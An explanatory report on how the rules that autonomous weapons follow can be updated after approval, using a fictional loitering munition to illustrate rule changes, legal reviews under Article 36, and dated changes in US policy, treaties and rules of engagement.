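# Updating the rules that autonomous weapons follow without certifying them again from scratch

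## The problem: changing rules and approvals tied to one version

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Before an armed force puts one into service, lawyers, safety engineers, testers and senior officials each examine one version of it, meant for one kind of use, under the laws and orders in force at the time. The weapon may then serve for many years, while governments sign treaties, ministries rewrite their policies, and commanders change their orders, sometimes from one day to the next. Engineers or operators have to adapt the weapon's behaviour to each new rule, and the authorities have to decide how much of their earlier examination still counts. If they repeat all of it, the weapon stays in storage or keeps following an outdated rule until they finish, but if they repeat none of it, soldiers go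 into battle with a weapon that nobody has examined in its present form.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above comes from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on such weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states and scholars use much the same idea. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and Lundgren and Wood find it broad enough to include missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar and even landmines (the directive itself leaves mines out of its scope). This breadth matters for updating because nobody can revise a landmine's one mechanical rule once the mine is in the ground, while a weapon that runs on software has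 many places where a rule could change.

The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets, or specific groups such as a particular formation of tanks, that an operator has selected. These weapons may search for, track and rank possible targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. An instruction to attack any tank of a certain model falls outside this definition because the operator has selected a type of target rather than particular vehicles. An operator-supervised weapon still counts as autonomous because it can fire without human input, even though a person can step in and stop it.

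Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. A group of government experts in Geneva agreed on wording for lethal autonomous weapons in 2026, which adds that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find that too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would broaden the definition further by treating the software that merges sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, a patch to this software on a server far behind the front would count as a change to a weapon.

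### How rules reach the weapon

International law is at the top of the hierarchy of rules. Treaties bind the states that have joined them. Customary law, meaning practices that states follow because they regard them as binding, also binds other states. Both protect civilians and hospitals but leave many details unspecified. For example, no treaty sets a minimum distance in metres between a munition and a hospital.

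National law and policy fill in some of this. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the American directive prohibits no particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. The directive instead sets conditions on design and review. For example, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or seek more input from the operator. These conditions can change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary in a letter that a hurried revision could weaken the reviews that keep such weapons within geographic limits and allow people to terminate an engagement.

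Doctrine, the official account of how a force operates, sits below policy. The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new edition describes future systems in which AI initiates an action while people monitor it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human still remains in the loop for critical decisions.

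Next, rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when, where, against whom and how they may use force. They can forbid attacks that the law would allow, as a government might do to avoid escalation, but they can never allow attacks that the law forbids. Finally, the orders for each mission set the area, the hours, the permitted targets and the places that nobody may strike that day.

A private company can add rules of its own. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that in early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic rejected contract changes removing its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. Pentagon policy now requires vendors to accept "any lawful use". A force that builds on a supplier's model may have to take the supplier's terms into account as well as the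 law.

All of these rules impose duties on people, not on the weapon. The Department of Defense directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. But the operator need not intervene again after activating the weapon, so any part of a rule that must hold during the engagement has to be built into the machine already or ensured by the conditions under which people launch it. Each rule change therefore requires translating an order for soldiers into one of those two forms.

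### Five approvals under one name

Strictly, certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a stated version of a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. People often use the word loosely for at least five weapon approvals, which different offices give based on different evidence.

A legal review is a state's formal check that a new or changed weapon can be used lawfully. In the United States, the military departments arrange a preliminary review before formal development and have the legal review completed before fielding. The reviewers assess the weapon together with its intended use. They do not rule on each future strike, and their opinion does not protect a commander who uses a lawful weapon against an unlawful target.

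Safety certification deals with mishaps, such as a warhead detonating during handling. It applies to a particular combination of hardware and software, called a configuration, and to a particular use. A Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 is unusually explicit about this, though only for weapons that counter drones. Once a system has passed its safety review for a given configuration and use, the services are to review it again only if a material change has introduced a new risk, according to the department's release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduces in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. (The present administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The release describes the first version of the memorandum, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, as Vincent (2026)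 reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

Operational testers check whether the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The results are specific to the version tested and to the terrain, weather, targets and countermeasures the testers chose. The American directive also requires testers to demonstrate, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, so the first approval includes a check that the system can be changed.

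Senior policy approval is a decision by high officials that the department should have a particular autonomous weapon at all. In the United States, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development, and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting at incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary can waive the requirement in cases of urgent military need. The approval may not cover a modified version whose algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those approved.

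Authority to operate on a network, the most ordinary of the five, can still delay a software update. To grant it, security officials accept the risk of connecting a particular system, with its software and interfaces, to military networks. The counter-drone memorandum calls for a single process that would cut this step from months to days or weeks for tested systems. It also treats the right to use radio frequencies as a separate hurdle.

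Because the five attach to different things, a change can invalidate one without affecting another. If an unaltered weapon is moved from a desert to a forest, its configuration stays the same, so the handling-safety evidence probably still holds, but the tests of how well it recognises targets may be of little use in predicting its performance in the forest. The memorandum makes use of this separation. Where another service or agency has already cleared a component, a configuration, a use case or a test result, approving officials must draw on the existing documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

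### A munition and three changes

The running example is a fictional loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. Its army has approved it to attack armoured vehicles inside a set area. Before launch, operators load a mission file with a map, the boundary of the area and the places to avoid. In flight, a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, classifies what is on the ground from camera images. The munition can complete its mission without radio contact.

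After the approval, three changes arrive:

- Change A: a new order widens the no-strike distance around hospitals.
- Change B: new rules of engagement end attacks on any declared enemy vehicle, meaning any vehicle of a force that the command has declared hostile. The munition may attack only vehicles that show hostile intent, for instance by preparing to fire.
- Change C: a new law requires that a person approve each target.

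It helps to sort such changes by how they affect the set of strikes the weapon may carry out, with each strike described by its target and circumstances. A tightening change only removes strikes from the set that the old rule permitted. A loosening change adds some. A change that removes a thousand permitted strikes but adds a single new kind still counts as loosening, because nobody has had reason to collect evidence about the new kind.

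Change A clearly tightens the rule. Suppose the distance goes from 500 metres to 1,000. The closed circle around each hospital grows from about 0.8 to 3.1 square kilometres, and every strike that is still allowed was also allowed before. Even so, the old tests may not cover everything the munition will now do. A munition that can no longer attack a tank near a hospital flies on, and may attack another tank that it would never have reached under the old rule. The old rule permitted that second strike too, but it may happen at the far edge of the area, late in the flight, in light that the testers seldom tried.

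Whether change B tightens or loosens the rules depends on how it is drafted. If the munition may attack only declared enemy vehicles that also show hostile intent, the change tightens them. If hostile intent alone is enough, a third force's armoured vehicles become possible targets for the first time, and the change loosens them. Either way, the munition needs a new predicate, meaning a yes-or-no fact on which the rule depends, which is "this vehicle shows hostile intent". Its learned component has only sorted vehicles by type. Earlier evidence that it can tell a tank from a lorry remains useful, but does not show whether it can tell a tank that is about to fire from one whose crew is trying to surrender.

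Change C removes strikes and adds none, so it too is a tightening. It would even move the munition into the semi-autonomous class of the American directive, provided the operator selects the individual target, and that class needs no senior policy approval. Although it is a tightening, it may be the most expensive of the three changes. The munition now needs a dependable radio link, a picture clear enough for someone to judge, and trained people at the other end. Engineers must also settle what it does while it waits for an answer and what it does when the link fails. The original version had no waiting state, so its tests cannot have covered one.

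### Where a rule can sit

The cost depends heavily on where in the system the rule is. There are five possible places, and many rules occupy more than one.

The easiest change is usually to a setting, such as the boundary in the mission file or the radius of a no-strike circle. If the hospital distance is stored as a setting, change A means entering a larger number and checking that the file loads correctly. This works well when the new value falls within the range the original testers tried. A radius far beyond that range could close off so much of a town that the munition behaves in unfamiliar ways, for example by circling in the few open gaps until its battery runs out.

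Engineers can also put rules in a rule layer, a separate part that checks each proposed action against written rules and can block it. They can then rewrite one rule without changing the learned component. Programmers could add the logic of change B, "block the strike unless the vehicle shows hostile intent", in an afternoon, but the layer could not itself determine whether a vehicle shows hostile intent.

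That would probably have to come from the trained weights, the numbers that a learned component acquires in training and that determine its output. No single weight stands for "hostile intent" or "keep away from hospitals". Engineers change the behaviour by training on new examples, which can also disturb cases that the component used to handle correctly, so they have to test far more than the rule that changed. Most armed forces cannot let the weapon keep learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood argue that a system which may alter its own program in real time almost certainly could not pass the testing required for fielding. The weights therefore stay fixed between deliberate updates, so there is a definite "version" that somebody can approve.

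With a language model, which generates text or plans in response to written input, a rule can instead go in a text instruction. If such a model planned the munition's missions, an officer could add "keep at least 1,000 metres from any hospital" to its standing instructions without programming. The model's weights would stay the same, but its behaviour might change, and it might follow the new rule in most cases and miss it in others. If an approval identified a version only by its software build, the changed system would still count as the approved version. The opposite problem arises when the supplier alters the model but the instruction stays the same. The White House memorandum addresses this risk by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval.

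Finally, a rule can be part of the operators' procedures. Planners can refuse to launch within reach of a hospital, which puts change A into effect today without altering the munition. This requires retraining and depends on tired people remembering the rule. Operators also cannot apply the rule after launch without a working link, so a procedure alone cannot deliver change C for a munition that flies out of contact and then finds its targets.

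Storing the same rule in more than one place creates another hazard. If the old hospital distance is in the mission file, in a planning checklist and, through old training examples, in the weights, then updating only the file leaves the old distance in the other two.

### When the world changes and the rule does not

A weapon may also need updating when its rules haven't changed. The enemy may weld cages onto its tanks or set out decoys, snow may cover roads that were dry in the training pictures, or a school may become a field hospital overnight. In the last case, the rule about hospitals is the same, but the map is wrong because it still shows a school.

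The two kinds of change damage the earlier evidence differently. After a rule change, the old test results still describe correctly what the weapon does, but some of that behaviour is no longer acceptable. If testers recorded a strike 700 metres from a hospital as a success, change A makes it a violation. Testers can sometimes rescore the stored results under the new rule. After a change in the enemy or the terrain, the requirement stays the same, but the results may no longer describe how the weapon behaves in its present surroundings. Rescoring does not help in that case, and someone has to collect new data.

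Rule changes also arrive in writing, with a date, which makes them easier to notice than an unannounced change such as a new kind of decoy. The American directive therefore requires monitoring for changes in the operational environment, the data inputs and the use of a weapon, and makes a monitoring regime one of the conditions for fielding. Practice may fall short of these requirements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is tiny, it includes surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

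A change in the rules can also change how the enemy behaves. An enemy who works out that the munition now stays 1,000 metres away from hospitals has a reason to park its tanks 900 metres from one. If it does, the vehicles the munition can still attack will be a different mix, in different places, from those the army used in testing.

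## How often the rules change: the documentary record

How easy it should be to update a munition's rules depends on how often the rules change, how much warning the army gets, and whether the changes permit fewer strikes or more. Public documents with known dates provide rough evidence on these points. Treaty duties have lasted for decades, national policies for two to ten years, and commanders' orders in Afghanistan for about a year each. Several of the best-documented recent changes loosened a rule.

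### Treaties

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines. No state had moved to leave it until Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania notified the United Nations of their withdrawal on 27 June 2025. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notification, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five countries border Russia and gave the threat from it as their reason. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, on 6 March 2025.

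These withdrawals ended legal duties that had bound the five states for about 13 to 22 years. All five still belong to an older treaty protocol that restricts how armies lay and record mines. An army whose drones are programmed never to scatter mines can leave them unchanged and stay within the law. If it wants the drones to scatter mines, it needs new evidence, as it would for any change that loosens a rule.

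Sometimes it is unclear whether a treaty duty still applies. The Mine Ban Convention does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead, which the text does not provide for. A programmer has to treat the ban as either binding on Ukraine or not, even though lawyers can dispute the question.

Making a new treaty takes far longer than leaving an old one. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

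In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Two Ukrainian reports, UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* and Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, relay a Washington Post account of the closed sessions. On the last day, over about 15 hours, the American and Russian delegations got several safeguards removed from the text: requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably", a clause on ethical considerations, and a duty for a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Главком adds that each of these delegations had about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments.

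The UNN headline overstates what happened, because no rule was in force to relax. But the deleted duty to verify targets closely resembles change C in the running example, the law that requires a person to approve each target. If the duty had survived and become binding, every state that joined would have had to make some version of change C to weapons like the munition. For now, such a rule would have to come from a national parliament or ministry. Deleting "reliably" similarly leaves the reliability requirement to national policy. American policy still requires reliable AI, as the June memorandum states, but the United States can revise that policy without the consent of other states, to which a treaty would have bound it.

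Press accounts of the September text mention no clause on weapons modified after approval, though they summarise only parts of it. States could still add one. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had formally proposed negotiations. Khaama Press reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach.

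Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

Even a binding protocol agreed in late 2028 would enter into force only six months after twenty states had accepted it. The convention's most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, was agreed in November 2003 and entered into force in November 2006. At that pace, new rules on autonomous weapons might start to bind around 2031, and only for the states that accept them. An army that follows the talks would have years to prepare for stricter rules of this kind.

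### American policy and doctrine

The Pentagon's directive is the best-documented national policy on autonomous weapons. The first version appeared on 21 November 2012, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it ten years and two months later, on 25 January 2023. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time, was almost the same as the present one.

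That revision was partly routine. The Department of Defense gave three reasons for it: changes in the department, changes in the world, and its own requirement to reissue directives within certain periods. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding paragraphs on ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make, and a working group to oversee the process. Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits on developing weapons and quoted Michael Horowitz, who presented the revision to reporters, calling it "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which considered the directive an inadequate response to the dangers, agreed that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. A developer who had complied with the first version would have had new paperwork but probably few new limits on what the weapon could do.

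The pace has since quickened, at least on paper. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, sets the 90-day deadline and the annual review for the directive, and also requires defence and intelligence agencies to review their other AI guidance every year. As the law firm Crowell & Moring points out, NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024, so the earlier policy lasted less than two years. An annual review need not produce a new rule each time. But there would be about 20 reviews during a weapon's 20 years of service, whereas at the earlier pace the directive would have been rewritten about twice.

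NSPM-11 also requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "steerable". The White House defines a steerable system as one whose internal workings people can influence so that it pursues the goals they set. The ability to change a system's behaviour is therefore itself a policy requirement. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing and verification, including methods for keeping high-security AI systems in service, but it does not specify how much testing an agency must repeat after a change.

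The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. Tan described the update as still pending on 24 July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The 2023 directive is the latest version with a confirmed public text, so the direction of the next one is uncertain. The memorandum emphasises removing barriers to rapid deployment, which suggests looser procedures. Gallego feared this when he asked the defence secretary how he would offset the risks of faster fielding and shorter testing. But the memorandum also requires rigorous testing. It calls for a classified annex as well, so some of the new policy may never become public.

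A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Those rules would then be harder to loosen, because a defence secretary can reissue a directive but cannot repeal a law. The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion, according to Arms Control Today. The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate had not taken up its own by mid-November. If Congress does not enact a final version by 3 January 2027, both bills will expire and the work will start again under Democratic committee leaders, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

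Targeting doctrine has changed more often than the directive. The Pentagon updated the doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, about 19 months later, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the latest revision came out of a "multi-year process". If so, officials were already working on the new edition when the 2024 one came out, and a contractor designing to the 2024 text was using rules already under revision.

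A new chapter in the April edition, on the future of targeting, suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". But the edition also expands the material on reducing harm to civilians, warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement. The chapter describes where the armed forces may be going and does not permit any particular strike, so it would not by itself justify an update to the munition. People outside the government have to rely on Bloomberg's account of the edition, because the newest public one dates from 2018.

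### Rules of engagement in Afghanistan

Commanders can change orders much faster than ministries change policy, and the war in Afghanistan left an unusually good public record of how they did it. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who led the NATO force there, issued a directive to reduce civilian deaths, and NATO published parts of it. He ordered leaders to limit air strikes on houses and allowed bombs and artillery against residential compounds only under "very limited and prescribed conditions", which NATO withheld for security reasons. The directive was a commander's guidance on how to apply the rules of engagement, and the rules themselves remained secret.

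The change affected pilots most when soldiers came under fire from a house and asked for a bomb. Before the directive, a pilot who had identified the house as the source of the fire could often bomb it. Afterwards, the soldiers were expected to consider other options first, such as pulling back, though they could still call in a strike in self-defence if nothing else would work. Foreign soldiers also had to let Afghan forces enter homes first.

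This change tightened the rules, but it would be hard to program. A munition could perhaps be trained to recognise a residential compound from the air. It would be harder for it to determine whether the soldiers have another way out, because that depends on their ammunition, their wounded and the ground behind them, most of which its camera cannot capture. McChrystal's directive came ten months after an earlier one of September 2008, and his successor, General David Petraeus, issued another in August 2010, so three commanders had issued instructions on the same subject in less than two years.

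The later changes closely resemble change B, the switch from declared enemies to hostile intent. After NATO's combat mission ended in December 2014, American forces could no longer attack a Taliban fighter merely because he belonged to the Taliban. He generally had to threaten them or their partners. President Obama widened the permission in June 2016 so that American aircraft could support Afghan operations more actively. The Trump administration went further. In October 2017, Defence Secretary James Mattis told Congress that he had dropped a requirement for the enemy to be near American or American-advised forces before aircraft could strike. Pilots could then attack fighters in a training camp or an assembly area with no friendly soldiers nearby.

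The limit that Mattis removed was a distance to friendly troops, which seems easy to encode as a number. An engineer could delete it from a rule layer in minutes. Removing it also allowed air strikes far from people on the ground, who could often help identify the target. Without their help, identification depends more on the aircraft's own sensors and earlier intelligence, so success rates recorded near friendly troops may not predict those for strikes on a remote camp.

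The rules for troops in a coalition also change when their government changes its national caveats, which are restrictions it places on its own troops within the joint force, for example on where they may go or when they may shoot. Germany had long interpreted NATO's rules in Afghanistan to mean that its soldiers could use lethal force only if an attack was under way or imminent. It dropped that reservation in the spring of 2009, and that summer it rewrote the pocket card of rules that its soldiers carried. German rules therefore loosened at about the time McChrystal was tightening the rules on air strikes for the whole force.

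If two members of such a coalition bought the same munition, each would need its own version of the rules. Lending a few munitions to an ally could then amount to a rule change, even if no government had changed its rules. The partners would also have to check that the borrowed munitions carried the right mission files, since a file prepared under one country's rules might permit a strike that the other forbids.

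### A supplier's terms

Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, a limit set by contract. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" policy on 9 January 2026, according to Arms Control Today. By about 1 October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

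Anthropic gave two reasons, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV: it did not yet consider the technology reliable enough for such weapons, and it held that humans should make the final decision to use force. It did not object to military work in general. The Pentagon used Anthropic's tools on classified networks and in operations against Iran, where the company's chatbot helped identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Washington Post account in Главком.

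In NSPM-11, the government argues that soldiers must be able to count on the systems they use. The memorandum therefore bars suppliers from changing, disabling or degrading a system without approval. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet issued with the memorandum, says the previous policy made the armed forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The memorandum also says public trust in the armed forces depends on an unbroken chain of command under elected leaders, and a supplier that could veto lawful missions would be outside that chain.

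Better evidence could settle only part of this disagreement. If tests showed that a model identified targets reliably, they would answer Anthropic's first objection, but not its second or the government's objection to letting a company decide. The government's authority to choose the missions does not affect whether the model is good enough for them.

NSPM-11 responds to such limits by directing agencies to bring in models from several suppliers and, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year. Ending a contract removes the supplier's restriction, but it can force a much larger technical change than the restriction did. If a model from a blacklisted company planned the munition's missions, the army would have at most a year under such an exception to replace it. The new model would have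 different weights and make different mistakes, so most test results from the old planner would be weak evidence about the new one, even if every rule of engagement stayed the same.

### Gaps in the record

Most rules of engagement are secret, and the publicly known ones are not a representative sample. McChrystal wanted Afghans to know that he was restricting air strikes, and Mattis wanted Congress to know that he had given his pilots more freedom. Small changes, such as adding three addresses to a no-strike list overnight, are not usually announced. The public record therefore probably misses the most frequent changes and may exaggerate how large and political a typical change is. It also covers the United States disproportionately, because the United States publishes more than most military powers. For several kinds of rule, the record contains only one or two intervals between changes,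 which is too few to estimate reliably how many updates a weapon will need in a year.

An official date can also be misleading. The corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, which Vincent reported on 10 November 2026, came about six weeks after he signed the first version. A developer who acted promptly on the first version might have had to check the work again.

Staff may also be slow to follow a written policy, or may not follow it at all. The Pentagon set out six principles for responsible AI in a 2021 memorandum. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten projects, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with those principles, according to KJZZ. The office that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The director of the audit noted that a memorandum carries less weight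 than a department instruction. Weapons may therefore change years after the date on a policy, or not at all.

In the table, the interval is the time between one version of a rule and the next, unless the entry gives another measure. "Neither" means the change did not directly alter which strikes are allowed.

| Level | Example | Interval | Tightening or loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Five European states leave the Mine Ban Convention, 2025–2026 | About 13 to 22 years of membership; six months' notice | Loosening |
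| Treaty | Lithuania leaves the Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2025 | About 13 years of membership; six months' notice | Loosening |
| Treaty | Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | More than ten years without a treaty; two more years agreed | Tightening, if states adopt binding limits |
| National policy | Directive 3000.09, 2012 to 2023 | Ten years and two months | Mostly neither |
| National policy | NSPM-11 replaces the 2024 memorandum | Less than two years; annual reviews from now on | Neither |
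| Doctrine | US targeting doctrine, September 2024 to April 2026 | About 19 months | Mixed |
| Rules of engagement | NATO directives in Afghanistan, 2008 to 2010 | Ten to 13 months | Tightening in 2009 |
| Rules of engagement | US rules in Afghanistan, 2016 to 2017 | A little over a year | Loosening |
| National caveat | German rules in Afghanistan, 2009 | No regular interval | Loosening |
| Supplier terms | Pentagon demands "any lawful use", January 2026; NSPM-11 follows in June | About five months | Loosening |

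## When the law requires a changed weapon to be reviewed again

The legal review is the only one of the five approvals that a treaty expressly requires. If a state had to repeat it for every new order or software patch, an army whose commanders rewrite their orders each year would have to keep reviewing the same munition. The treaty does not specify how large a change must be to require a new review. Governments, the Red Cross and scholars have proposed different thresholds, and the same update can require a new review under one but not under another.

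### Article 36 and the states it binds

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state can approve a weapon with conditions if only some uses would be prohibited, but one that would be illegal in every use stays out of service. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not possible misuse.

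In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun. Tests show that it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Its reviewers could approve it with a checklist that keeps commanders within the conditions where it works. If something later changed, lawyers could compare the change with the checklist's written limits. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting, whose report Buchan cites, thought such records would show whether a weapon needs a further review or its commander only needs legal advice.

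Few states seem to do any of this. About 20 of the protocol's 174 parties are known to have a review procedure, according to Natalia Jevglevskaja's *Same but Different* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol but do review their weapons.

It is doubtful whether customary law also imposes the duty on states outside the protocol. So many states have joined that few remain whose conduct could show that states feel legally bound to review weapons even without the treaty. The United States expressly denies that Article 36 reflects customary law and conducts its reviews as a matter of policy. Israel praises legal reviews without calling them obligatory.

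The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also relies on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges every state to "respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. The ICRC argues that a state cannot do this without checking its new weapons. Buchan agrees, but thinks this duty is narrower than Article 36. Article 1 requires a check against the law of war before a weapon enters service, while Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law. Lawyers would therefore have to start reviewing a software update under Article 36 while engineers were still considering it, but under Article 1 they could wait until just before soldiers loaded it.

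Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which are equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan puts Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in this group because they suggest targets, even though people make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. If a program at headquarters drew up the loitering munition's target lists, a state that belongs to the protocol might have to review an update to that program. The United States might not have to, unless lawyers regarded the program as an integral part of the munition.

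A state that buys a weapon has to review it itself and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. The same should apply to a major update. If a manufacturer sent an update to five armies, each government would have to make its own judgement, and they could reach different conclusions because they had joined different treaties.

### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not define "new". The ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* reproduces the list of what states should review from the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews. One entry covers an existing weapon "that is modified in a way that alters its function", and also a weapon that is modified after passing a review. The second part of the entry sets no minimum size for the modification, so read literally, it would require another review even after an engineer fitted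 a better battery.

The list also includes how forces will use a weapon under their doctrine, tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures. A new order could therefore matter to a reviewer even if nobody had altered the weapon. Buchan reads the treaty more narrowly here. He takes a "method" of warfare to be a general way of using a weapon, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones, and excludes the particular tactics and procedures that soldiers follow.

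The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reported in 2019 that an update to the ICRC guide was coming. Buchan still cites the 2006 edition in 2026, so lawyers seem to be working from a text written before weapons used modern machine learning.

Buchan sets the threshold at a material change, which reviewers have to judge case by case. In his examples, a state needs a new review if programmers modify software that defends its own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks, but not if engineers make an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. Britain's Ministry of Defence set a lower threshold in 2016, when it promised a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

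The advantage of the British wording is that a programme manager cannot avoid review by calling a change minor. But almost every useful update changes a capability, so a ministry that followed the wording strictly would review most of them. Buchan's test avoids this, though both of his examples are easy cases. Updates are harder to judge when they change how well a weapon achieves its purpose but not the purpose itself, as most retraining does.

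### The American triggers

American policy has several triggers for a new review, each tied to a different approval. Colonel Andrew McKee, the Judge Advocate for United States Army Europe-Africa, and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough, who teaches law at West Point, describe the legal ones in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Directive 2311.01, on the Pentagon's law of war programme, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. As they describe it, the requirement applies however small the modification is.

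The US Army has a more exact rule in Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019). According to McKee and Colclough, the original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. The Army's National Security Law Division must then review the weapon again. The two rules are compatible if lawyers read "modified" in the directive to mean "substantially modified", but a cautious lawyer could just as well read the directive literally and review every modified weapon.

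Reviewers normally determine whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If it passes, they also examine how the force intends to use it and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement. A software update will rarely change the finding on unnecessary suffering, since the warhead is the same. It could change the finding on whether the weapon is indiscriminate if it made the weapon much worse at recognising targets.

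The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which is due for an update, requires the military services to arrange legal reviews of modifications to autonomous weapons. These reviews must cover domestic as well as international law, so they are broader than the review under Article 36.

A substantial difference in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new senior policy review only if it puts the modified weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The need for review therefore depends heavily on how officials worded that approval. Adding a second tank model could require a new review if they approved a munition "to attack tanks of model X in open desert", but probably would not if they approved it "to attack armoured vehicles in rural areas".

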